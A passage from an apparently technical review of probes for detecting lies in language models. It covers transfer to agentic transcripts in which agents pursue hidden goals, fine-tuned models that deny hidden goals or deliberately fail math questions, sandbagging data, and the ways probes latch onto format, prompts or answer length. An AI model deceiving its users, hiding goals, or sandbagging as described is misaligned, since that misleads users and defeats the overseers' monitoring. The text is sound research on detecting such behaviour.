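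On held-out training data from the largest Qwen model, the linear probes had a mean AUROC of 0.925 and the small transformer 0.998. In the agentic tests, the four designs scored within 0.05 of one another on most of the larger models. The exception was Kimi K3. On SHADE-Arena, the two more elaborate designs reached 0.98 and the linear probe 0.89. On BashArena, the elaborate designs scored at least 0.97, while the linear probe and the small network scored between 0.73 and 0.85. A direction therefore transfers well to agentic transcripts from some models and much less well to those from others, even with the same training data.

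More training data helped, but only slightly at the largest dataset sizes. Increasing the training set from 39,000 to 152,980 transcripts raised the linear design's AUROC by 0.003 to 0.007, depending on the model, and the small transformer's by 0.004 to 0.026. The researchers see no clear sign that performance has levelled off.

Training on a wider variety of lies made surprisingly little difference. The researchers trained 640 probes, holding the number of transcripts constant while drawing them from between one and 28 families. Of 108 comparisons, 16 showed a clear gain from more families and one showed a small loss. With 39,000 transcripts, the number of families changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005. Hopkins and colleagues found a similar result when they combined datasets, although their detectors transferred far worse. A possible explanation is that 19 of the 28 families share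 the same follow-up format, so adding families changes the topic of the lies more than the features that matter for transfer.

The shift to agentic data is also smaller than it looks. After each step, the researchers appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes", neither of which the agent wrote. This puts each step into the question-and-answer format of most of the training data, and the lie being scored is still scripted. The system prompt also instructs the agent to pursue the hidden goal, so the test doesn't show that the probe catches misbehaviour the agent wasn't told to carry out.

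A probe might detect that instruction instead of the agent's actions. The test partly guards against this, because steps taken before the agent starts on the hidden goal count as negatives although the instruction is the same. For the largest Qwen model, there were 11,021 steps from honest attempts and 5,875 of these earlier steps. A probe that perfectly detected the instruction and nothing else would outrank all the honest steps and tie with the earlier ones, giving

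AUROC = (11,021 + 0.5 × 5,875) / 16,896 ≈ 0.83

The best probes score far above this, so they must also use something else. That could be the agent's behavior, but it could also be how far the attempt has progressed, because every step after the first sign of the hidden goal is labeled positive, whatever the agent does in it.

On SHADE-Arena, the strongest language model that judged the agents by their visible actions alone reached an AUROC of 0.977, and the best probes scored only 0.010 higher. This result shows that the probes transfer to long agentic transcripts, but it gives little evidence about whether the probes respond to anything beyond the visible text.

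Changes in format still mattered for the weaker models. Nemotron-3 normally drops the reasoning from earlier steps when it processes a transcript. When the researchers kept it, AUROC for the smallest version's probes fell by 0.13 to 0.17, to between 0.47 and 0.60, while AUROC for the largest version's probes changed by less than 0.02. Only 5.5 percent of the training transcripts contain reasoning, so a probe could easily have learned features that long reasoning disrupts. The wording of the follow-up question also mattered more for the smallest Qwen model, where it changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33, than for Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more, where it changed AUROC by at most 0.06.

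### Lies the text doesn't reveal

The floor is much lower when the same reply can be honest from one model and a lie from another. *Telling FIBS* includes three such tests, none of which resembles most of the training data.

In one test, the researchers gave a model a hint favouring another option after it had answered an exam question the same way in ten out of ten attempts. They compared replies that kept the original answer with replies to the same question that abandoned it, excluding any that mentioned the hint. The two elaborate designs consistently beat the linear one in this test. In another test, models developed in China answered politically sensitive questions without being told to lie, and all four designs had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. However, the researchers kept only replies that a judge rated as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, and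 the two groups didn't have to answer the same questions, so differences in topic could have helped the designs tell them apart.

In the last test, the researchers asked seven of Cooney and colleagues' models, and one they had trained themselves, about hidden goals the model had and goals it didn't have. They used only the replies in which the model denied having the goal. The small transformer's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, about 0.82 on the two with a hidden belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 on the one that deliberately fails mathematics questions.

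This result is much better than Cooney and colleagues' balanced accuracies of 0.50 to 0.65, but the studies differ in several ways. AUROC, unlike balanced accuracy, needs no threshold. The probes are also larger, and the researchers trained a separate one on each fine-tuned model's activations. They kept only lies that a language model could recognise from the reasoning. The probe's median AUROC was 0.908, no better than the 0.913 for a score based on the probabilities the fine-tuned model assigned to admitting and denying that it had been untruthful.

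The cleanest comparison comes from the researchers' own model. When the system prompt says the user is a business customer, the model recommends a fictional cloud provider whenever the user asks about graphics processors, and it denies having this goal. When the prompt says the user is a free customer, the model doesn't have the goal, so the same denial is true. For business customers, the probe separated the false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.997. For free customers, both kinds of denial are honest, so the probe should have scored about 0.5 (chance), but it scored 0.745.

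So the probe responds to something besides the falsehood. It may be detecting the topic that the model learned to be secretive about, or a trace of the trained goal that remains even with free customers. At a threshold that flagged 2 percent of honest answers, the probe caught 94 percent of the false denials and flagged 2 percent of the true denials, so this extra signal would rarely cause a false alarm.

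Balancing may have contributed to all of these results, but the experiments don't show how much. They vary the amount of data, the number of families and the design of the probe, but never compare the balanced dataset with an unbalanced one. The researchers had 208,145 transcripts after removing doubtful labels and before balancing. Training a probe on a random sample of these, equal in size to the balanced dataset, would allow that comparison.

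## Does balancing covariates improve transfer?

In most studies that compare balanced with unbalanced training data, balancing improves transfer, especially when the covariate's correlation with the label is reversed in the target setting. But balancing usually also adds examples, and few researchers have kept the amount of data constant. The studies are also poorly suited to detecting overcontrol, because in most of them the target data is labeled by the same rule that guided the balancing.

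### Role-play answers under one prompt

The most direct evidence comes from von Klinski and colleagues, who added forced-opposite questions to a set of simple true and false statements. Their main transfer test uses 8,916 role-play answers that Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B gave to 1,486 yes/no questions. The personas include five that exist in the real world, such as a flat-earther, five from fiction, such as a Party member from Orwell's *1984*, and five from history, such as a medieval physician. The prompt names the persona but doesn't tell the model how to answer. The first author checked every question and answer by hand.

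Most earlier probes do well when each answer follows the prompt that produced it, but they could do so by detecting the persona prompt. The stricter version removes that cue by putting both answers after the same persona prompt. In this version, the true answer is the less likely one and disobeys the prompt, whereas in the original data it was the more likely one in 83 percent of pairs.

### Truth against likelihood, belief and compliance

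Because the persona data reverse several covariates at once, von Klinski and colleagues also built three smaller tests to examine them separately.

- **Likelihood** (200 examples). The model sees a quiz in which wrong answers earn points and most of the earlier answers are wrong. By the final question, the wrong answer is the more likely one in every pair.
- **Persona belief** (200 examples). The model plays a character who privately believes something false, for instance that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt says that the reply may agree or disagree with that belief.
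- **Compliance** (400 examples). The correct answer breaks a formatting instruction, and the wrong answer obeys it.

They compared their new probe with eight earlier probes and an adapted version of one of those eight. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. A higher AUROC means the probe more often ranks correct answers above incorrect ones.

| Training data | Own prompts | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
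|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New probe: statements and forced-opposite questions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Closest predecessor: statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Statements without chat format | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
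| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Follow-up question, "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |

The new probe can be compared fairly cleanly with its closest predecessor because both use logistic regression on layer 20 and read the token that ends the reply. Under the shared persona prompt, the new probe raises the AUROC from 0.885 to 0.976, so the share of pairs in the wrong order falls from 11.5 to 2.4 percent. On compliance, the AUROC rises from 0.105 to 1.000. On likelihood, it stays at 1.000. The predecessor probably already scored that high because its negated statements had broken the link between likelihood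 and truth.

The compliance result is weaker evidence of transfer than its size suggests, because the test closely resembles the added training data. In both, only the false reply follows the instruction. Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the perfect scores unsurprising. The persona data are a better test of transfer because they use full sentences about subjects such as medicine and astronomy and don't explicitly tell the model to answer wrongly. They still resemble the forced-opposite questions in having a yes/no format and a system prompt that favours the false answer.

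Von Klinski and colleagues also placed both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt, where the true answer is again the likely and obedient one. The new probe scored 0.978 there and its predecessor scored 0.976. In the two-feature example, the unbalanced direction does better in a target that keeps the covariate, but here balancing did not measurably lower the score. Both scores are close to 1, though, so the predecessor had little room to do better.

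This control also rules out the simpler explanation that the earlier probes failed because they were applied to text the model wouldn't normally have produced under the given prompt. One of the two answers is such text under either shared prompt, so the probes should do badly under both. But the average AUROC across all ten probes was 0.798 under the assistant prompt and 0.676 under the persona prompt.

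### What caused the improvement?

The new probe has both forced-opposite questions and a third topic, the symbols of chemical elements. Von Klinski and colleagues separated their effects by changing one at a time.

| Version of the probe | Shared persona prompt | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Statements without chat format, last word | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| The same, end-of-turn token | 0.898 | 0.164 |
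| Chat format added (the predecessor) | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Forced-opposite questions added, same two topics | 0.975 | 1.000 |
| Third topic added (the new probe) | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The third topic made almost no difference, so the improvement over the predecessor came from the forced-opposite questions. But the largest gain on the persona data came from reading the activation at a different token, which is unrelated to balancing.

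Besides reversing the link between truth and obedience, the forced-opposite questions introduce system prompts, yes/no questions and one-word answers. To isolate the effect of balancing, a control could add the same number of questions in the same format, but with an instruction to give the correct answer, so that the true answer is still the obedient one. If the AUROC then stayed near 0.885, the reversed link would be the likely cause of the gain. Von Klinski and colleagues' ablation doesn't include this control.

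### A probe that passes the tests and still fails

The pattern also holds for the two Gemma models, but with some odd exceptions.

| Probe | Persona prompt, Llama 3.3 | Persona prompt, Gemma 3 | Persona prompt, Gemma 4 | Compliance, Llama 3.3 | Compliance, Gemma 3 | Compliance, Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New probe | 0.976 | 0.900 | 0.988 | 1.000 | 0.988 | 1.000 |
| Closest predecessor | 0.885 | 0.668 | 0.215 | 0.105 | 0.035 | 0.044 |
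| DolusChat | 0.901 | 0.934 | 0.955 | 0.032 | 0.989 | 0.355 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 0.595 | 0.171 | 0.141 | 0.625 | 0.990 |

On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000 on likelihood, 1.000 on persona belief and 0.990 on compliance. A researcher with only those three tests would have concluded that it was free of confounds. It also scored 1.000 when each answer followed its own prompt, but only 0.171 under the shared persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues take this as a sign that other confounds remain to be found. The model may be answering the follow-up question in character, and a sincere flat-earther wouldn't think he had lied.

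On Llama, the DolusChat probe had the worst compliance score of all, 0.032, but the best persona score of any earlier probe. Among the nine earlier probes on Llama, the rank correlation between the compliance and persona scores is about −0.2, so a better compliance score didn't predict a better persona score. A probe might respond strongly to whether an answer follows explicit formatting rules but only weakly to whether it suits a role.

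The DolusChat results also show that the covariates a direction follows depend on more than the training data. Probes trained on DolusChat got the compliance test almost perfectly backwards on Llama and almost perfectly right on Gemma 3. On Gemma 3, the DolusChat probe also scored higher than the new probe on the persona data (0.934 versus 0.900). DolusChat was itself partly balanced, because its truthful and dishonest replies share the same prompt. The new probe scored only 0.693 on Gemma 3 for the British wizard from the Harry Potter books, well below its average.

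These experiments probably could not have detected overcontrol, because every target uses the same definition of a lie, which doesn't include intent. If intent to mislead were part of lying and balancing had removed it from the new probe, the probe could still get a perfect score. Whether the persona's belief is a confound also depends on the definition, so high scores can't justify balancing it.

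### Changes of writing style

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, changed the style of the replies instead of their relation to an instruction. Kumar trained the probes on answers to 1,000 factual questions, each asked once with a system prompt to answer honestly and once with one to answer falsely. The probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on held-out questions for four sizes of Gemma 3. Kumar then had the models answer in eight styles, including pirate speech, slang and sarcasm.

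| Model | AUROC, plain style | Mean AUROC, eight new styles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.000 | 0.652 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.000 | 0.759 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.000 | 0.609 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.993 | 0.485 |

Kumar's explanation is that the two system prompts also cause small differences in wording, which the probe learns. A style instruction then overrides those differences, and larger models follow it more closely.

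To test this, Kumar added honest and deceptive answers in four of the styles to the training data and tested the probes on the other four. Style doesn't predict the label in the added data, and the accidental differences in wording should predict it less reliably than before. On the unseen styles, the mean AUROC was 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. Kumar concludes that the failure came from narrow training data.

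However, nearly nine-tenths of the rise in AUROC from 0.485 to 0.983 on the largest model came with a change of layer. Kumar selected a new layer for this experiment, moving from layer 27 to layer 34, where the probe trained without any styled answers already scored 0.921 on the same four styles. The added data raised the AUROC by only 0.062, almost the same as the 0.063 gain on the 4B model. So the collapse on the largest model seems to have been mostly due to the layer Kumar used. Accuracy in plain style couldn't have identified the fragile layer, because the probe was nearly perfect in that style at both layers.

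Kumar also found that the probe detects the deceptive prompt even when the model answers correctly. This happened in 29 to 41 percent of the "deceptive" examples, despite the model being told to answer falsely. If the probe tracked falsehood, it should score these answers like the honest ones, giving an AUROC near 0.5. Instead, it separated them from the honest answers with an AUROC of 0.999 on the 4B model and 0.998 on the 27B model, about the same as for successful lies.

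The style tests can't reveal this problem, because the styled answers come from the same pair of system prompts. The wording changes in the target, but the order to deceive still perfectly predicts the label. Kumar accepts that the augmented probe may only have learned to recognise the prompt more reliably. Overcontrol would also be hard to notice here, since a probe that lost every signal except the order to deceive could still score well. The unaugmented 27B probe scored only 0.460 on role-played deception and 0.147 on MASK. Testing the augmented probe on those datasets would show whether more varied wording helps with other kinds of deception.

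Medical data give a similar but weaker result. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that training a truth probe on four writing registers together partly closes the transfer gap between them. But variety helps only if it changes something the probe relies on. Changing the factual statements hardly affected the deception probes of Natarajan and colleagues, even when some statements used if-else constructions.

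Other researchers have removed an obvious cue from the training data. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) compares emotion probes trained on texts full of emotional keywords with probes trained on clinical vignettes that have none. In every model, probes trained on the vignettes transferred better to the keyword texts than the reverse. The paper attributes this to a purer emotion signal in keyword-free text. But texts with keywords are probably also easier to classify, which would produce the same asymmetry even if both probes were equally pure. Testing both probes on a third set of texts would avoid this problem.

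### Targets close to the added data

Some of the largest reported gains come from tests on the same kind of data as the balanced training set. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) studied probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested or used by an ordinary person. Such probes are usually trained on benchmark questions and casual chats, which also differ in format. Devbunova rewrote casual requests as benchmark questions and added conversational prompts from a test dataset to cover all four combinations of format and context.

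| Prompts classified as tests | Unbalanced probe | Balanced probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test prompts | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary chats rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The unbalanced probe clearly follows format. But the balanced probe's scores come from a held-out fifth of the same four datasets it was trained on, so they don't measure transfer. There is also a new confound, because both kinds of ordinary prompt started as chats from the ShareGPT collection, and neither kind of test prompt did. A direction that detected ShareGPT requests would separate the classes just as well.

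Devbunova tried both probes on prompts from outside the four datasets, taken from AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests. Neither probe classified any of them as tests. Since researchers wrote these prompts to test models, this looks like a failure to transfer that balancing didn't fix. But the paper defines evaluation as testing capabilities, so it's debatable whether the probes should have flagged these prompts.

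Jayabahu's experiments have a similar limitation. In the game with an ally and a rival, one set of probes was tested on Gemma-2-9B models trained to lie to rivals. At the last layer, probes fitted only on ally trials had a mean AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials. Adding rival trials to the training data raised it to 1.000 in all three training runs. This shows that a direction can represent the true bit in both roles, but not that balancing helps in a third, because the training data now included the test setting. The ally-only probe also reached 1.000 on rival trials at earlier layers, so using one of those layers would have fixed the problem without new data.

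### Dropping dimensions without naming a covariate

Instead of balancing the data, researchers can restrict a probe to a few directions they expect to carry the concept. They don't have to name the confound to do this. The training examples also stay the same, so a change in transfer can't come from a change in the amount of data.

In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) chose the directions by asking Llama 3.2 3B to play different characters. For deception, they used eight characters who hide information, such as a spin doctor, seven who disclose it, such as a whistleblower, and the default assistant. They averaged the activations over each character's answers to get one vector per character. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to get three persona axes. The probe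 learns only from each activation's positions on those axes.

In tests of transfer among five deception datasets and among five sycophancy datasets, the probe limited to the persona axes transferred better than a probe on the full activations for most pairs of datasets. The gains were largest on pairs where the full-activation probe did badly, partly because those pairs had the most room to improve. The persona-axis probe did worse on a few pairs where the full-activation probe had transferred well, and in some cases where probes were tested on their own dataset.

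Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, instead looked for a useful subset of the 100 largest principal components of the training activations. They trained on role-played deception with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested on insider trading and sandbagging. In one method, they added components one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved AUROC in the target setting. In another, GPT-5-mini read the source examples with the highest and lowest values on each component, described the contrast, and rated how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. They kept the 19 components that twice received the highest rating given to any component.

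| Probe | Uses target labels? | Reporting an insider trade | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| All activations | No | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Components chosen by GPT-5-mini | No | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen by target AUROC | Yes | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Probe trained on the target | Yes | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The third row's weights came from the source, but target labels were used to choose its components, so it is an upper bound and not a fair transfer result. Without target examples, GPT-5-mini's selection closed 78 percent of the gap to that bound on insider trading and 25 percent on sandbagging. The 19 components with the highest variance did much worse on both, as did a probe trained on the 81 components GPT-5-mini rejected.

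Mahadik and Skapars also fit the persona axes without target labels. But they explored several families of characters before settling on these, and they don't explain how they chose. If they compared the families by score on the test datasets, target labels influenced the axes indirectly.

These methods compare restricted and full probes on the same target, so they can show that a probe has lost something useful, as in the dataset pairs that got worse under the persona axes. But the comparison doesn't show whether the lost features were part of deception or a confound that the two datasets shared. Yoo and Skapars report a component with the same ambiguity. GPT-5-mini rated it 3 out of 10 because it mainly separated talk of illness and leave from talk of projects, but the search guided by target labels selected it for both insider trading and sandbagging.

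### When balancing makes transfer worse

None of the truth or deception studies above found a clear case of balancing a named covariate lowering a direction's AUROC in a new setting. The closest case among truth directions is Marks and Tegmark's number comparisons, where balancing weakened the direction's steering effect but improved its accuracy. Older work on other classifiers shows clearer losses, most of which have an ordinary explanation.

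Balancing often means discarding examples. *When More is Less* (2023) studies classifiers that predict disease from data pooled across hospitals, where the hospital can predict the diagnosis. Adding a second hospital's data improved performance on the worst-served group in 61 cases. In 26 of those, balancing the disease rate between the hospitals then made performance worse, probably because it discarded data. Balancing helped more consistently when the dataset size was fixed.

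Balancing covariates by deleting examples also shrinks the dataset, and a simple control for this is to delete the same number of examples at random. *Fresh in memory* (2025) uses this control for probes that detect how recently a model was trained on some information. Balancing seven statistics of the model's output predictions hurt the probes more than random deletion did at only two of the last ten token positions. At the other eight, a researcher without the control could have mistaken the effect of a smaller dataset for an effect of balancing.

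Another kind of loss looks more like overcontrol. In counterfactual augmentation, people create closely matched pairs by making the smallest edit to a text that changes its label. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) tested this method on SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. The edited data improved transfer to a different dataset only with fewer than about 2,000 training examples. Beyond that, comparable unedited data transferred better, so a lack of data can't explain the loss.

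Transfer probably depends on how varied the edits are. If editors create every contradiction by inserting "not", the matching unintentionally balances other genuine signs of contradiction, such as a different number or an opposite word. These signs are the same in both halves of a pair, so they no longer predict the label. In line with this, more types of edit improved transfer in the 2021 experiments even when the amount of data stayed the same. Matched pairs for a concept direction carry the same risk if every lie in them differs from the truth in the same way.

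Results from other text classifiers are mixed. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that training on edited examples was no better than training on a similar number of ordinary ones and could make models less robust to difficult cases. But *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (2021) reports better performance outside the training domain and mixed results within it, the pattern that removing a confound should produce. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) argues that balancing generally involves a tradeoff, because too little leaves spurious correlations in the data and too much discards meaningful signal.

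## Does failed transfer show that balancing damaged the concept?

Suppose a researcher balances disobedience in her dataset of lies, and the new direction has an AUROC of only 0.55 on agentic transcripts. Even if balancing removed only disobedience, this result doesn't show that disobedience was part of lying. The unbalanced direction might have failed on those transcripts too. And if balancing did cause the failure, disobedience may just have been a confound that still predicted the label in the transcripts.

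Failed transfer is weaker evidence that balancing damaged the concept when undamaged directions also fail often. If a researcher initially puts the chance of damage at 10 percent, and damaged directions fail 90 percent of the time and undamaged ones 60 percent, the failure raises that chance to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.54), or about 14 percent.

### Failure without balancing

The 60 percent is made up, but transfer failures are certainly common. A 2026 replication of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' work reused their released role-play, insider-trading and sandbagging replies, which Llama 3.3 70B had generated. The replication ran these replies through five smaller models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, it trained one probe per dataset and tested each probe on the other two datasets. The mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from the training dataset, but 0.468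 across the 30 cross-dataset tests. The replication didn't balance any covariate, so overcontrol can't explain the drop.

The average combines two kinds of failure. Probes trained on role-play ranked the sandbagging replies backwards in all five models, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273. The other 25 tests averaged about 0.52, close to chance.

### Scores below chance

If balancing had removed everything that lets the direction separate lies from honest replies in the target setting, the two would get similar scores and the AUROC would be about 0.5. An AUROC of 0.2 means the direction responds to something whose correlation with the label is reversed there. Overcontrol doesn't cause this reversal on its own, but it can expose a reversed confound that the lost part of the concept had outweighed.

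Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, trained probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on HaluEval, a benchmark of correct and hallucinated answers. AUROCs ranged from 0.18 to 0.47 across six models. The training data were already balanced by topic, because TruthfulQA gives correct and incorrect answers to the same question, so the topic can't predict the label. Someone looking for overcontrol might conclude that this balancing had damaged the concept.

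Answer length may be a simpler explanation for the result on HaluEval. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction* (2026) points out that people wrote the dataset's correct answers and a model generated the incorrect ones, which are 11.6 tokens longer on average. A probe that gives longer answers a higher truth score would therefore favour the incorrect ones.

Length barely predicts the label in TruthfulQA, where a probe based only on length had an AUROC of 0.54. But a direction's score can still depend on length if the activations don't represent truth and length in perpendicular directions. Suppose truth raises the score by 1.3 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.82 when answers are equally long. If each extra token raises the score by 0.22 standard deviations, HaluEval's longer false answers gain about 2.6 relative to the true ones, and the AUROC falls to 0.19. These effect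 sizes are only illustrative, but they show how a covariate can reverse the ranking in the target even if it was balanced in the source. Authorship could have a similar effect.

Cho and colleagues instead emphasise that the TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions are nearly orthogonal, with an absolute cosine similarity of 0.08. This doesn't explain the reversal, because a direction orthogonal to the difference between HaluEval's class means would usually score about 0.5, not 0.18. As with the truth directions in Ying and colleagues' comparison, an ordinary cosine near zero is a poor guide to how two directions rank real examples.

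### What a refit in the target can show

The table compares HaluEval with SciQ, a set of science exam questions. When Cho and colleagues refitted the probes on HaluEval, the AUROC rose to between 0.977 and 0.992. They conclude that each dataset has a correctness signal, but that its direction differs between datasets.

| Model | TruthfulQA probe on HaluEval | Refitted on HaluEval | TruthfulQA probe on SciQ | Refitted on SciQ |
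|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 0.266 | 0.977 | 0.542 | 0.579 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.472 | 0.982 | 0.541 | 0.641 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.181 | 0.992 | 0.611 | 0.830 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.237 | 0.984 | 0.676 | 0.953 |

On SciQ, the refitted probes' scores rise from 0.579 to 0.953 as the models get better, as expected if the probes depend on factual knowledge encoded in the model. On HaluEval, the probe on even the smallest GPT-2 scores 0.977, although that model's activations barely separate right from wrong science answers.

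A classifier can do well on HaluEval without using a language model. According to *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction*, picking the shorter answer is right 95.9 percent of the time, and a classifier that only counts the words in an answer has an AUROC of 0.966. *PARALLAX* (2026) reports 0.98 for its text-only baseline and flags any method based on a model's internal states that doesn't beat this baseline by at least 0.05. No probe could pass that test on HaluEval, because it would need an AUROC of 1.03 and the maximum is 1. The refitted probes may well be detecting length or authorship, so their high scores don't show that the TruthfulQA probe missed a truth signal.

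The sandbagging data have the same problem. Probes trained and tested on them had AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00 in every model, including the 1-billion-parameter model. But most deceptive replies are to questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and most honest ones are to questions from MMLU. Predicting deception from the benchmark alone gives an AUROC of 0.946.

A refit is also useful when it scores poorly. GPT-2's TruthfulQA probe had an AUROC of only 0.542 on SciQ, but the refitted probe reached only 0.579. Transfer lowered the score very little because there was little to detect. GPT-2's probe recovered 53 percent of the headroom between chance and the refit, while Qwen2 7B's recovered only 39 percent despite its much higher AUROC. GPT-2's share is imprecise because its headroom is so small, but it is no evidence that the TruthfulQA direction had lost part of the concept.

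### Several sources instead of one

A direction trained on one dataset can fail to transfer even when a more general direction exists. Cho and colleagues tested this by training on three of four datasets (TruthfulQA, SciQ, CommonsenseQA and the fact-checking set FEVER) and testing on the fourth. Training on three datasets instead of TruthfulQA alone raised the average AUROC on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER from 0.660 to 0.905 for Qwen2 7B and from 0.394 to 0.806 for Mistral 7B. GPT-2 stayed at chance.

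Because the test dataset was left out of training, this result is better evidence for a shared direction than Ying and colleagues' joint probe. It also counts against overcontrol as the reason for the original failure, since the TruthfulQA examples were just as balanced in joint training as before. But joint training probably used more examples as well as more varied ones. Mistral's cross-dataset AUROCs also had a standard deviation of about 0.20 across seeds, so its apparent reversal at 0.394 may be partly chance.

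This experiment did not include HaluEval, so we don't know whether joint training would fix the worst failure. GPT-2's lack of improvement is also hard to interpret. All the models below 1 billion parameters were base models and all the larger ones were instruction-tuned, so the cause could be either size or instruction tuning.

If joint training fails, there may be no general direction to find. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program could find each attack through a new search of possible moves, with no internal feature for "discovered attack" that a probe could detect. They expect simple kinds of deception in language models to have separate mechanisms. In that case, a direction fitted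 on one kind would fail on another no matter which covariates the researcher balanced.

### Layers, tokens and fitting methods

The same training data can give a direction that transfers or one that doesn't, depending on how the researcher reads the activations. Poulis and colleagues found that transfer varied with the layer, and the choice of tokens also matters.

A follow-up to the small-model replication investigated the reversed scores on sandbagging. The role-play replies are free-form dialogue, while the sandbagging replies are structured multiple-choice answers, so an average over the whole reply might mostly reflect format. The follow-up fitted one role-play probe using this average and another using an average over only the last four tokens of the reply. It tested both probes on 912 sandbagging replies with Llama 3.2 3B, first as written and then with each reply replaced by a fixed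 sentence giving the same answer.

| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original replies | AUROC, fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole reply | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

On the original replies, averaging only the last four tokens removed the reversal, but the ranking was only slightly better than chance. With the fixed sentence, both probes still ranked the replies backwards, and using the last four tokens made the ranking slightly worse. Correcting a formatting error in some of the follow-up's training replies changed each AUROC by less than 0.01.

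The choice of tokens only partly explains the reversal. Using the fixed sentence also removes the reasoning behind each answer while keeping the old label, so it's debatable whether the new text is deceptive. The effect also may not hold for other models. In earlier tests on Gemma 2 9B, using the fixed sentence hardly changed the AUROC when the probe averaged the whole reply.

The replication also averaged over reasoning that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had left out of their scores. Its poor results therefore don't show that their probes would fail in the same way.

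The fitting method can matter just as much. Cho and colleagues fitted one probe on all 3,584 dimensions of Qwen2 7B's TruthfulQA activations and another on five dimensions chosen by partial least squares, which finds the directions that vary most closely with the label. The smaller probe raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.64 on SciQ, from 0.47 to 0.61 on CommonsenseQA and from 0.69 to 0.79 on FEVER. Both probes used the same training examples and labels, so a researcher who used only the full activations could have blamed the data for a problem with the fit.

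### Are the target labels right?

Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have examples of strategic deception that they can label with confidence. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something, so the label depends on the model's beliefs and goals.

Some false answers may be reflexes. For example, researchers have fine-tuned a model to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice, and it probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. Other false answers may be fiction. In the insider-trading test, the model plays a trading bot called Alpha, so it may be writing a character who deceives a manager, without itself intending to deceive the real user. In a MASK scenario, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent who falsely assures the President that all documents are safe. Its reply described the agent's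 posture and steady voice, as a short story would, but it would still count as dishonest under MASK's rules.

A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in the system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini stop claiming to be Qwen. Under MASK prompts, though, telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked. If Gemini had come to believe it was Qwen, its claim was a mistake rather than a lie.

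The labels in the target dataset can make a good direction look damaged. Suppose a researcher balances role-play so that her direction no longer flags fictional characters, then tests it on a dataset where those characters' lines are labeled as deception. Her direction will score worse than the unbalanced one because, as she intended, it doesn't flag those lines.

Labels based on a model's written reasoning avoid some of this guesswork, but any deception the model doesn't spell out then counts as honest. Factual labels can be wrong too. *HalluLens* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 models explain "wiki" as a Hawaiian word, which is reasonable but disagrees with TruthfulQA's answer that the letters don't stand for anything.

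The effect of random label errors is easy to calculate. Let A be the AUROC with correct labels, f₁ the share of examples labelled deceptive that are really honest, and f₀ the share labelled honest that are really deceptive. If the errors are otherwise unrelated to the scores, then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − f₁ − f₀)(A − 0.5)

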